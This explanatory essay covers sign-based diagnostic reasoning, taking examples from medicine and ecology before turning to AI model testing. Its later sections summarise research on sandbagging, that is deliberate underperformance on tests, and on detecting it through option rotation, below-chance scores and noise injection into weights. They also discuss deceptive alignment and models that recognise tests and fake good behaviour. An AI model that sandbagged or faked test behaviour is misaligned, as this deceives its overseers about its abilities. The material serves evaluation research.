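Acromegaly is harder still, because the same disease can produce all three responses. Its usual cause is a pituitary tumour that releases growth hormone. In healthy people, a glucose drink lowers the hormone, though the exact mechanism is unclear, according to *Comparison of oral versus intravenous glucose exposure on plasma growth hormone levels* (2026). In patients with acromegaly, the hormone may fall partway, stay the same or rise, as *Paradoxical GH increase after oral glucose load* (2023) describes. Because the hormone also falls in healthy people, the direction alone cannot rule the disease out.

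Doctors therefore use a threshold. *The Biochemical Diagnosis of Acromegaly* (2021) describes a guideline under which they exclude acromegaly if growth hormone falls below 1 microgram per litre. Some experts propose 0.4 for more sensitive assays. Malnutrition, kidney failure and uncontrolled diabetes can also keep the hormone from falling, so doctors check a second hormone, IGF-1, which most of these conditions do not raise.

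Splitting the row for acromegaly in two may help. Growth hormone rises after glucose in about a third of patients, and a study of nearly 500 found that this group was older at diagnosis and had smaller, less invasive tumours. *Genetics of Acromegaly and Gigantism* (2021) offers a possible explanation. Some of the tumours have unusually many receptors for GIP, a hormone the gut releases after a person swallows glucose, so the GIP released during the test may stimulate the tumour. If so, "acromegaly" covers at least two faults, and glucose should raise growth hormone in one.

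Doctors also have to agree on what counts as a rise, because growth hormone levels fluctuate even without a test. *To test or not to test* (2026) lists definitions with thresholds from 20% to 30% above the baseline. One newer definition also requires the peak to come within 90 minutes. A tester who chooses a definition after seeing the data can report a rise where another definition would show no change.

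### When a direction cannot be derived

A change often affects the measured response through several paths. The sign of each path is the product of the signs of its links, so a path with exactly two negative links is positive. The total effect is the sum of the effects along all the paths. If every path has the same sign, the total has that sign too, whatever the strengths of the paths. If the paths have opposing signs, the sign of the total depends on their relative strengths.

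Suppose that lynx eat both rabbits and foxes, and foxes eat rabbits. An extra lynx reduces the number of rabbits directly, but it also removes foxes that would have eaten rabbits. Say that it eats 20 rabbits and 5 foxes a year (the numbers are invented). If each of those foxes would have eaten *k* rabbits, then

change in rabbits = −20 + 5*k*.

The extra lynx leaves 5 fewer rabbits when *k* = 3 and 5 more when *k* = 5. The diagram of who eats whom is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the number of rabbits will rise or fall.

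The nerve test also involves two opposed paths. Each shock uses up some of the nerve ending's ready acetylcholine, which weakens the next response, but it also leaves some calcium behind, which strengthens it. The calcium clears in a fraction of a second, so when the shocks come slowly it is gone before the next one, and the response falls. When they come quickly, the calcium accumulates, and in Lambert-Eaton syndrome the response rises. Physiologists can predict both the fall and the rise only because they know roughly how long each effect lasts.

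Engineers draw such paths as signed directed graphs, in which each arrow is marked plus or minus. *An algorithm for diagnosis of system failures in the chemical process* (Iri et al., 1979) used these graphs to trace faults in chemical plants. Each measured variable is classed as high, normal or low, and the algorithm searches for a starting point from which arrows with consistent signs lead to all the abnormal readings. If coolant lowers a reactor's temperature and heat raises its pressure, too little coolant could explain why both readings are high, but too much could not. Automatic controls make diagnosis harder because a controller may keep the temperature normal by opening the coolant valve wide, and then only the valve's position reveals the fault.

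Levins (1974) developed loop analysis, a related method for ecosystems, in *The Qualitative Analysis of Partially Specified Systems*. It predicts whether each species in a balanced community will become more or less common after a lasting change. The ecologist multiplies the signs along each path from the change to the species, accounts for feedback among the species not on that path, and adds up the results. If some results are positive and others negative, the direction remains undetermined.

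*The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments* (Yodzis, 1988) examined how often this happens. Yodzis took published food webs, assigned random but plausible strengths to the links, and calculated the long-term effect of each species on the others, repeating this many times. The sign of an effect often changed from one draw to the next, so an ecologist could know which species eat which and still not know whether removing a predator would help its prey.

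Part of the reason is the number of paths. If ten variables all affect one another directly, there are 109,601 paths from any one to any other that don't visit a variable twice. Real food webs have far fewer links, but even a modest web has many indirect paths.

A tester can reduce the problem by measuring something closer to the change, with fewer paths in between. For example, the tester can measure the timing of a prolapse murmur instead of its loudness. The tester can also block one path and observe the effect of the other, which is rarely possible in a patient or a forest but often possible in a computer program.

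### Two proposals for AI models

Researchers have not agreed on a list of the faults an AI model can have. Engineers can write down every calculation a model performs, but they only partly know which calculations produce which behaviour. Two frameworks from 2026 are attempts to organise the possible faults, one modelled on medicine and the other on psychological testing.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) gives diagnostic criteria for five syndromes. In one, a model's instructions conflict with the dispositions it acquired in training. In another, its behaviour worsens gradually under stress and then changes abruptly. The others are deceptive alignment (good behaviour in tests that hides different aims), a slide from flattering users to deceiving them, and a failure to adapt to context. The criteria include required features and rival diagnoses to rule out, but not which way a given probe should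 move a given measurement for each syndrome. A tester could therefore use them to name the rows of a sign table but not to fill in the cells.

Jeong also proposes four scales of temperament, including one for how much a model's output changes when its input changes. The scales measure the size of a response, not its direction.

The framework is more useful for the row that predicts a healthy model's response, because Jeong describes in detail what went wrong when that row was missing. In a simulated struggle for survival, the language model Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time with one assigned persona and 15% with another. Jeong first classified this as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis. A healthy heart can beat irregularly on a treadmill, and nobody had established how a healthy model behaves under such pressure.

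Comparing models with one another does not solve the problem. Jeong scanned the internal activity of three models of similar size and found that Gemma spread its processing across all its layers, while Llama concentrated it in the first two. Either one looks abnormal if the other is the standard. Jeong's remedy is to compare each model with itself before and after a change, as a provocation test does.

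One of Jeong's experiments nearly produces a sign table. Jeong compared three models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions. Each model continued the sentence "The capital of France is" while Jeong silenced, amplified or otherwise altered one internal component at a time. Jeong measured the response by counting the alterations that changed the model's top prediction.

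| State of the original model, as Jeong interprets it | Model | Predictions changed before tuning | After tuning | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No circuit for the fact | Gemma | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 | Up |
| Weak circuit | Llama | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 | Down |
| Strong circuit | Qwen | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 | No change |

A circuit here is a group of components that together produce an answer. Jeong presents the result as evidence that a scan of the original model can predict the effect of tuning. But the rule came after the results and has three rows for three cases, so no case was left to test it on. All the results come from one sentence, and Llama's improvement consists of two predictions.

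The original Gemma's perfect score shows only that it kept predicting a generic next word across the 30 alterations, because its top prediction was "a", not "Paris". The tuned version did predict "Paris", so the before and after scores measure the stability of different answers. A fairer test would be to scan a fourth model, write down the expected direction, and only then tune the model.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes profiling models on eight dimensions, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it resists pressure from the user. The method centres on controlled changes. The tester rewords a question, reorders the evidence or adds a claim of authority, then checks whether the answer changes when it should not. The paper treats instability as a general warning sign, whichever way the answer moves.

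In Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, the tester asks a factual question and then disagrees with the answer. A sycophantic model shifts towards the user's view, so the response does have a direction. But a model that knew little about the subject might shift the same way because it took the objection as evidence. They do not set out how models with such rival faults would respond, and the test needs predictions for at least two faults to tell them apart.

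### Deriving one direction for a language model

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's account of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported as fact, offers a better starting point. They separate two causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. A model may be bad at telling questions it can answer from those it can't, or it may tell them apart well enough but answer too readily. They stop at this distinction, but the theory can also predict a response for each fault.

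Suppose a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and the model may decline to answer. Each question produces some evidence in the model that it is answerable, and the model answers when that evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve for each type of question, with a lower mean for unanswerable questions. The probe is an instruction to answer only when sure, which raises the threshold. The score is the percentage of answerable questions the model answers minus the percentage of unanswerable questions it answers.

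The instruction lowers this score by making the model answer fewer answerable questions, and raises it by making the model answer fewer unanswerable ones. In the invented example below, the curves have a standard deviation of 1. Their centres are 2 units apart in the first model, which answers too readily, and 1 unit apart in the second, which discriminates poorly. The first model's threshold starts half a unit below the midpoint between its curves, and the second's starts at the midpoint. The instruction raises both thresholds by half a unit.

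| Invented model | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers too readily, before | 93% | 31% | 62 |
| Answers too readily, after | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| Discriminates poorly, before | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| Discriminates poorly, after | 50% | 16% | 34 |

Both models wrongly answer 31% of the unanswerable questions before the instruction and 16% after it, so a tester who counted only these false answers could not tell the two faults apart. The score distinguishes them because it rises in the model that answered too readily and falls in the one that discriminated poorly.

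This holds for any bell curves of equal width, because the score is highest when the threshold lies at the midpoint. A small increase therefore helps only a model whose threshold was too low. But if the instruction raised the over-ready model's threshold by more than one unit, its score would fall too.

The derivation also assumes that the instruction changes only the threshold. In a real model, the instruction might also improve discrimination by making the model reason more carefully. This third path could raise the poorly discriminating model's score too. Researchers would have to check for this on models whose fault they already know.

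### Can testers know the directions in advance?

The best reason to think researchers can predict how a model with each fault will respond is the control they have over the model. They can copy it and change only one copy, so that the two differ only in the probe, and they can repeat a test thousands of times. They can also record the model's activations and switch off one path to measure another. Ecologists with this much control over a food web could have settled the direction of many of the responses that Yodzis found undetermined.

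Testers also need to predict only the direction of the response. The simplified pressure formula for heart valves gets the direction right even where it gets the size wrong, and a crude theory of a language model might do the same. For some faults, the direction follows from the definition, as a sycophantic model is one that moves towards the user's opinion. Predicting the direction correctly is then a weaker success, because the test measures the symptom without finding its cause.

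Yodzis's results, however, are discouraging because he started with a complete list of links, which nobody has for a language model. Random noise in the weights of a sandbagging model, for instance, could lower its score by damaging the ability being tested or raise it by disrupting the sandbagging. One name may also cover several mechanisms, as "acromegaly" seems to. Jeong found that the same kind of training made one model more fragile and another less fragile, and left a third unchanged.

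A further objection is that a language model, unlike a heart, may have learned from its training text which response counts as evidence of a fault. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that an advanced model may recognise familiar tests and imitate good behaviour. They recommend varying the wording, tone and order of the material, since no model could memorise every combination. This makes the individual questions harder to memorise, but the expected direction is the same in every variation, so a model that had learned it could still fake the response.

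These objections apply most strongly to faults with broad names. Nobody could now fill in the row for deceptive alignment with much confidence, because the label does not specify what inside the model produces the behaviour. A threshold that is too low is a much narrower fault, so its expected response is easier to defend. A tester can note beside each cell whether its sign comes from theory, from confirmed cases or from models built with the fault, and leave the cell blank if there is no good source. A table with blanks can still distinguish two faults if their remaining cells differ.

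When the probe is a change to the input, the row for a healthy model is often the easiest to fill in. A sound model should change its answer when the edit changes the correct answer and keep it otherwise. Jeong came to a similar view after first taking Gemma's 30 unchanged predictions as a sign of robustness. A model that never changes its answer may be robust or merely rigid, and the tester can tell which only by knowing when the answer should change.

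## Changing the input when the correct response is known

Anyone who can use a model can easily submit an original input and an edited one and compare the outputs, without access to the model's weights or activations. The tester needs to know only how the answer should change, not the right answer to either version.

Software engineers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

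R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system, x₁ the original input and x₂ the edited one. Whenever the inputs stand in one relation, the outputs must stand in another. If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, for example, a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another should give the same verdict on both. Cho and colleagues found a pair of paraphrases on which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different verdicts. At least one verdict had to be wrong, whichever it was.

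The paraphrase test is an invariance test, which checks that the output stays the same after an edit. A directional test uses an edit that should shift the output in a particular direction.

### From CheckList to a catalogue of relations

Engineers had used metamorphic relations on ordinary software since 1998. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought both kinds of test to language models in a method called CheckList, the source of the directional test for these models. In one test, they added a sentence such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. The model's rating of the tweet should not become more positive, so they counted a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of the time, Amazon's 5.0% and Microsoft's 0.8%.

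Those products are long out of date, but later tests share a weakness of the rule, which forbids only a rise. A model would pass even if the added sentence had no effect on its output.

Cho and colleagues searched papers from 1998 to mid-2024 and collected 191 relations for language tasks, all from work published in 2018 or later. Most require the output to stay the same, and the next largest group requires only that it change. A few specify the direction of the change, and nearly all of these are for judging sentiment. For instance, changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger.

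Cho and colleagues ran 36 of the relations on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the relation in 18% of tests on average, but the rate ranged from 0 to 80% across relations. The researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. If that share held throughout, every 100 tests would include about 11 real faults and 7 false alarms.

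Many false alarms arise because the relation itself does not hold. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies and warn that even a close paraphrase can differ in ways that justify a different answer, so a strict relation produces false alarms and a loose one misses real failures. In one of their examples, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label "positive" unchanged. That is right for a label, but if the model gives a numerical score, the score should rise.

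Chance can also produce violations, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its answers to the original and edited inputs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the edit has no effect. Cho and colleagues did not find randomness to be a major problem in their experiments, but a tester can easily check for it by running the unedited input twice. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each test and comparing the distributions of answers.

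### Directions taken from medical guidelines

In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) propose 12 relations for models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients. Ten require that the predicted risk not fall when the patient gets older or sicker, and two require that it not change with a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the recorded ethnicity.

One of the ten concerns lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The tester raises a patient's lactate above 4 millimoles per litre, a level that guidelines associate with septic shock, and leaves the rest of the record alone. The predicted risk of dying in hospital must not fall, apart from a small tolerance:

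new risk ≥ old risk − 0.01.

The model passes for a patient whose predicted risk falls from 30% to 29.5% and fails for one whose risk falls to 28%. As with the airline tweets, it also passes if the prediction doesn't change, so a model that gave every patient the same risk would satisfy all 12 relations.

AUROC, the standard measure of such models, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It would reveal that useless model, but a model can rank patients well overall and still respond in the wrong direction, lowering its predicted risk when lactate rises.

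Wu and colleagues set out five steps for validating a relation before anyone relies on it.

| Step | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Find a guideline or other authority for the direction | Done |
| Clinician review | Ask two or three intensive-care doctors, and revise or drop relations with under 80% agreement | Planned |
| Direction check | See whether the outcome moves the claimed way in real patient records | Planned |
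| Realistic changes | Choose clinically sensible amounts and exclude impossible values | Done |
| Formal type | Record whether the output must not fall, must not rise or must not change | Done |

The direction check is the most important of the five, because a plausible direction can be wrong, as the secretin test for gastrinomas shows.

Even this check is imperfect, because it tests for a correlation across patients, who differ in many ways at once, whereas the relation describes a change in one measurement with the others held fixed. For example, sicker patients may have lower blood pressure because they take a drug that lowers it, and then the direction of the correlation could differ from the direction the relation specifies.

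Wu and colleagues tried the method on a simpler problem, predicting heart disease from a public dataset of 303 patients. They trained three models and tested five relations on the 61 patients they had held back. The models had respectable AUROCs, between 0.849 and 0.900. The table gives the number of held-back patients for whom each model broke each relation, calculated from the paper's percentages.

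| Change to the record | Predicted risk must | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 5 years older | Not fall | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Resting blood pressure, 15 mmHg higher | Not fall | 41 | 19 | 30 |
| Cholesterol, 30 mg/dl higher | Not fall | 49 | 28 | 18 |
| ST depression, 1 unit higher | Not fall | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Sex swapped | Not change | 53 | 39 | 17 |

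(ST depression is a change in the electrocardiogram that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood.)

These counts overstate the number of faults, partly because some of the relations are doubtful. Men get heart disease earlier than women, so a good model may well change its prediction when the tester swaps the patient's sex. The 53 violations for ST depression in the logistic regression are one fault repeated. That model multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, and the weight for ST depression is negative, so raising ST depression lowered the predicted risk for every patient. For the other eight patients, the risk fell by less than the tolerance, so the test did not count a violation.

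The violations do not show why the weight was negative. The model may have been compensating for other measurements that carry much the same information, or the outcome labels may have been reversed. Wu and colleagues give the share of patients with heart disease as 54.5%, but in the original dataset it is 46% (139 of 303), and a copy with reversed labels circulates widely. A model trained on reversed labels would predict the absence of heart disease, so its output should fall as ST depression rises. Comparing ST depression in the two groups of patients, as the direction check requires, would have distinguished between these explanations.

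They also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007. They report a large change in violations as well, but only because no tests ran on the faulty models. A reading of 130 had become −130, and adding 15 made it −115. The filter for impossible values exposed the fault by excluding every patient, so the relation was never tested on these models.

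### Taking the evidence away

If a question can be answered only from an image, a model without the image should either decline to answer or do no better than guessing. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, chose 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

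GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 67.4% to 37.1%, and OpenAI's o3 from 61.7% to 37.7%. Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 66 questions correctly, and guessing would give about 35, so the gap is too big to be luck.

Accuracy fell in every model, so the direction of the response doesn't separate a model that relies fully on the image from one that relies on it only partly. The tester has to judge whether accuracy fell far enough, which makes this a threshold test. The threshold is at least not arbitrary, because the number of options determines it.

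GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is arguably the best response when the images are missing, but it produces the lowest score, so a tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

A score above chance shows that the model got some answers without the image, but not how. The questions are public, so it may have memorised them during training. It may also have learned which diagnoses are common, or which option tends to be right in a given set. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) show in *Mirage* how well a model can score using such cues. They trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

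The same researchers removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in confident detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. So a tester who announces the removal will underestimate how much the model can do without the image.

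Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks, but some of those questions may not have been flawed. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the rule would delete nearly half of a benchmark that had no flawed questions.

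It is harder to tell whether a model used the image on a particular question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels each answer by comparing it with the answer the model gives without the image, and treats the label only as a proxy. A model might read the image correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gradually removed the information in medical images by blurring them or adding noise in steps, ending with a black square. The models could answer "I don't know". Only one of the three models, MedGemma, had enough confident correct answers at the start to be worth following. A careful model should mostly have stopped answering by the time its share of confident correct answers fell to what it could get by always giving the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still answered between 16% and 100% of the questions,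 depending on the dataset and on whether the images were blurred or noisy, so a tester who used only one dataset could have called it cautious or reckless.

### How the response varies with scale

The size of a response can also vary widely between models. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish. They then corrupted the steps in five ways, using 100 problems for each. The most damaging corruption was a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 8.

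| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a false sum | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 80% | 22% | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96% | 61% | −35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 99% | 96% | −3 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 97% | 89% | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not disclosed | 97% | 98% | +1 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal compared the corruptions by dividing each model's accuracy after the corrupted steps by its accuracy after the correct ones. For false sums, this ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in model size. For irrelevant extra steps, it barely changed, because even most of the small models stayed accurate despite them. The slopes are approximate because the sizes of several commercial models are estimates, but the gap between the smallest and largest models is not in doubt.

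A threshold set on small models would be useless for large ones. A fall of 8 points would be very good for a model with 3 billion weights, but it is the largest fall among the models known to have more than 100 billion. In the strongest models, the response is so small that even its direction is uncertain, because a change of one or two problems in 100 could easily be due to chance.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine models partway through their own written reasoning, on problems that all nine had solved. Larger models again recovered better, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones.

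One of their edits only reworded the reasoning, so it should have been a standard invariance test. They compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was unchanged, but accuracy still fell. Rewording tended to remove phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models seem to rely on these expressions of doubt to catch their mistakes. The edit kept the meaning of the reasoning but changed something else that affected accuracy, which would have been hard to guess from reading the paraphrases.

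### Edits that separate two explanations

In most of these tests, the tester knows how a healthy model should respond but not how each fault would change the response, so only the healthy row of the sign table is filled in. A violation shows that something is wrong, but many faults could have caused it. Wu and colleagues list six kinds of fault that violations might reveal, from spurious correlations to a mixture of Celsius and Fahrenheit in the temperature field, but they do not say which relations each fault would break.

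To get closer to a diagnosis, the tester needs an edit to which two possible explanations predict different responses. Gu and colleagues found one when they replaced the wrong options in their 175 questions with irrelevant ones from other questions. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Wrong options replaced | Accuracy without the image | Accuracy with the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
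| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

A model given the image can easily rule out irrelevant options, so its accuracy rises. Without the image, the model seems to rely on the familiar set of options for clues, so its accuracy falls, in this case to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini showed the same trends.

The version without the image serves as a confirmed case of the fault, because a model cannot use a picture it never received. A tester could therefore make the same edit with the images in place and, if a model's accuracy fell, suspect it of answering from the text. But a model may use both the image and the text. Its two responses would then partly cancel, as those of the two murmurs do in a patient with a stiff valve and a muscular obstruction.

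A tester can also predict which wrong answer a fault should produce. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, Mark has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons and gives away half. When they changed the 56 to 54, GPT-4o mini answered 27 instead of 28. A model that relied on the false sum would answer 27, whereas one that was just bad at arithmetic could have given any number. Gemini 3 Flash, given a different problem with a false sum, called it a typo and worked out the right figure.

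Gu and colleagues could have done something similar with another of their tests, in which they swapped the image in 40 questions for one that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignores the image should stick to its original answer, but one that misreads the new image could choose any of the others. Both errors lower accuracy equally, so the tester would need to record which wrong option the model chose.

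*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to study deliberate underperformance, without access to the models' weights. A model told to do badly could work out the right answer and avoid it, or it could largely ignore the options and favour certain letters. To tell these apart, Cacioli rotated the ten options in each of 2,000 questions, so that every option got a new letter. If the model is avoiding the right answer, its choices should follow the content to the new letters, but if it favours certain letters, its choices should stay on the same letters.

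Three small models answered every question in both orders, once honestly and once under an instruction to underperform, for a total of 24,000 trials. Only Llama-3-8B complied. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini each lost less than three percentage points.

Llama's honest answers were spread fairly evenly over the ten letters. When told to underperform, it chose E 51.2% of the time, and E, F or G about 80% of the time. After the rotation, it chose E 49.9% of the time, and E, F or G still about 80% of the time. Cacioli measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.027 between the two option orders and 0.386 between honest answers and underperformance.

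The clustering of answers on E, F and G is suspicious, and because it persists after the options are rotated, it doesn't come from where the tempting options were. Stability alone is not a sign of sandbagging, because answers spread evenly over the letters would also stay evenly spread after a rotation.

The results for individual questions were less clear. Before collecting the data, Cacioli had decided to call the behaviour position-tracking only if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3%, followed the content on 19.7% and did neither on the rest. The planned test was therefore inconclusive.

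After the rotation, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. It chose E about 50% of the time, so it would have been right about that often at E if the content of the options had not affected its choices. The extra 22 points suggest that its knowledge still had some effect on its answers.

These results all come from one small model given one blunt instruction. Nobody has measured how often an honest model, perhaps confused by a prompt, would cluster its answers in the same way, so the test's specificity is unknown. A more capable model could also avoid detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

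## Adding noise to a model's weights to find withheld ability

A tester with a copy of a model's weights can disturb the model itself as well as the questions it is given. The closest AI counterpart to the Valsalva strain is adding random noise to the weights and checking whether the model's test score rises or falls. Noise damages whatever the weights do, so the score should fall if the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A sandbagging model's score may rise, because the noise can disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability being hidden.

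Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which appeared online in 2024 and then at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Two effects of the same noise

Noise can reduce both how often a sandbagging model holds back and how well it answers when it tries. Let *w* be the share of questions on which the model holds back, *l* its accuracy on those questions, and *a* its accuracy on the questions it tries to answer. Then

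score = *w* × *l* + (1 − *w*) × *a*.

An honest model never holds back, so *w* is 0 and its score is *a*, which falls as the noise increases. In a model that holds back on every question, *w* starts at 1 and *a* drops out of the formula, so damage to the ability doesn't lower the score while the model isn't using it. If *l* stays the same, the first small dose of noise can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

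The score rises noticeably only if the noise disrupts the holding back before it disrupts the ability. In the invented example below, all three models could get 80% on a test with four options per question, but the two sandbagging models get 20% when they hold back. Noise easily disrupts the holding back in the first sandbagging model but not in the second.

| Noise | Honest model | First sandbagging model: questions held back | Its score | Second sandbagging model: questions held back | Its score |
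|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Weak | 76% | 60% | 42% | 100% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 44% | 100% | 20% |
| Strong | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 23% |

The second model's score hardly changes, because the noise has destroyed its ability by the time the model stops holding back. The cell for sandbagging and noise in a sign table should therefore read "up or no change". Nobody can yet tell by inspecting a model which of the two kinds it is.

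### Five hundred noisy copies

Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every weight, drawing each change at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The strength of the noise is the curve's standard deviation. They tried strengths from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five draws at each, so testing one model on one benchmark takes about 500 noisy copies.

They summarised the result as an improvement ratio, the model's best score under noise divided by its score without noise. The first sandbagging model in the example would have a ratio of 44 / 20, or 2.2.

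Noise raised the scores of models that Tice and colleagues had told to underperform, and of password-locked models, which had been trained to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. They also tested Mistral Large in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. This is the most realistic of the three cases because testers worry most about models that sandbag on their own initiative. Mistral Large's ratio was 1.515 in this setting and 1.075 when it answered honestly, and the noise restored its full performance.

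In their main table, every standard model has a ratio of at most 1.143, and every sandbagging model has a ratio of at least 1.178. Any cut-off between those values would sort the models perfectly, but the gap is narrow, and a tester who picks a cut-off after seeing the results can't rely on it for the next model. They also trained a classifier to recognise sandbagging from a model's response to noise. It correctly classified 96.2% of the models held back from its training, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier.

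Accuracy alone doesn't determine sensitivity or specificity. If both were 96.2%, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 25, and if both were 86.7%, about 6.5. For a tester who thought there was a 5% chance that a model was sandbagging, a positive result would raise that estimate to 57% in the first case but only 26% in the second.

### How the improvement ratio can mislead

The best score is the maximum over all noise strengths, including zero, so the ratio can't fall below 1. An honest model whose score collapses at the slightest noise has a ratio of 1, and so does a model whose score doesn't change at all. An honest model's score was expected to fall, but the ratio doesn't show whether it did.

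Luck also inflates the best of many scores. Suppose an honest model gets 100 of 200 questions right, and each noisy copy changes the outcome on 40 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The average score would stay at 100, but a typical copy would gain or lose about six right answers. The best of 20 such copies would gain about 12, giving a ratio of 1.12. If the model had started with only 60 right answers, the same gain would give a ratio of 1.20, higher than that of the least responsive sandbagging model in the main table. Averaging over several draws reduces this effect, while choosing among a hundred noise strengths increases it. A tester can largely remove the problem by choosing the best noisy copy on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

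An honest model with a high score has little room to improve. A model that scores 85% without noise can't have a ratio above 1.18, because no score exceeds 100%. Testers will mostly suspect models that score low, so the more useful comparison is with an honest model that scores low because it lacks the ability. Such a model is also the most likely to get a high ratio by luck.

A very low starting score inflates the ratio further. Tice and colleagues report one ratio of 10.286, which is possible only if the score without noise was below 9.8%. Guessing on questions with four options would give 25%, so this model was probably avoiding the right answers. A rise from 7% to 72% would produce this ratio, but so would a rise from 2.4% to 25%, in which case the noise would only have replaced deliberate wrong answers with random ones.

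A score that far below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge even without adding noise. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory problems, since someone who has really forgotten should be right about half the time on two-choice questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for this sign in three small models on ten-option questions, where guessing would score 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the three scored far below chance. Qwen-2.5-7B got 2.4% in economics, compared with 54.6% when it answered honestly.

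If noise made Qwen's economics answers random, its score would rise to 10% and its ratio would be about 4. But Llama-3-8B still scored 41.8% in psychology when it was told to underperform, so random answers would lower its score. The direction of the response can therefore depend on how the model was told to do badly, even when the noise uncovers no ability.

### Did the noise recover real ability?

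To answer this, a tester needs the actual scores and the score expected from guessing. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) provide both in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, for four larger models that they had prompted to answer incorrectly. They tuned the noise on separate questions and reported the average of five trials instead of the best, which avoids most of the luck in the improvement ratio. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), hazardous knowledge (WMDP) and school science (ARC), and guessing would score about 25% on each.

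| Model told to sandbag | MMLU, before and after noise | WMDP, before and after noise | ARC, before and after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24%, 33% | 25%, 33% | 17%, 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27%, 56% | 30%, 49% | 18%, 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47%, 46% | 49%, 42% | 48%, 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17%, 41% | 15%, 25% | 7%, 30% |

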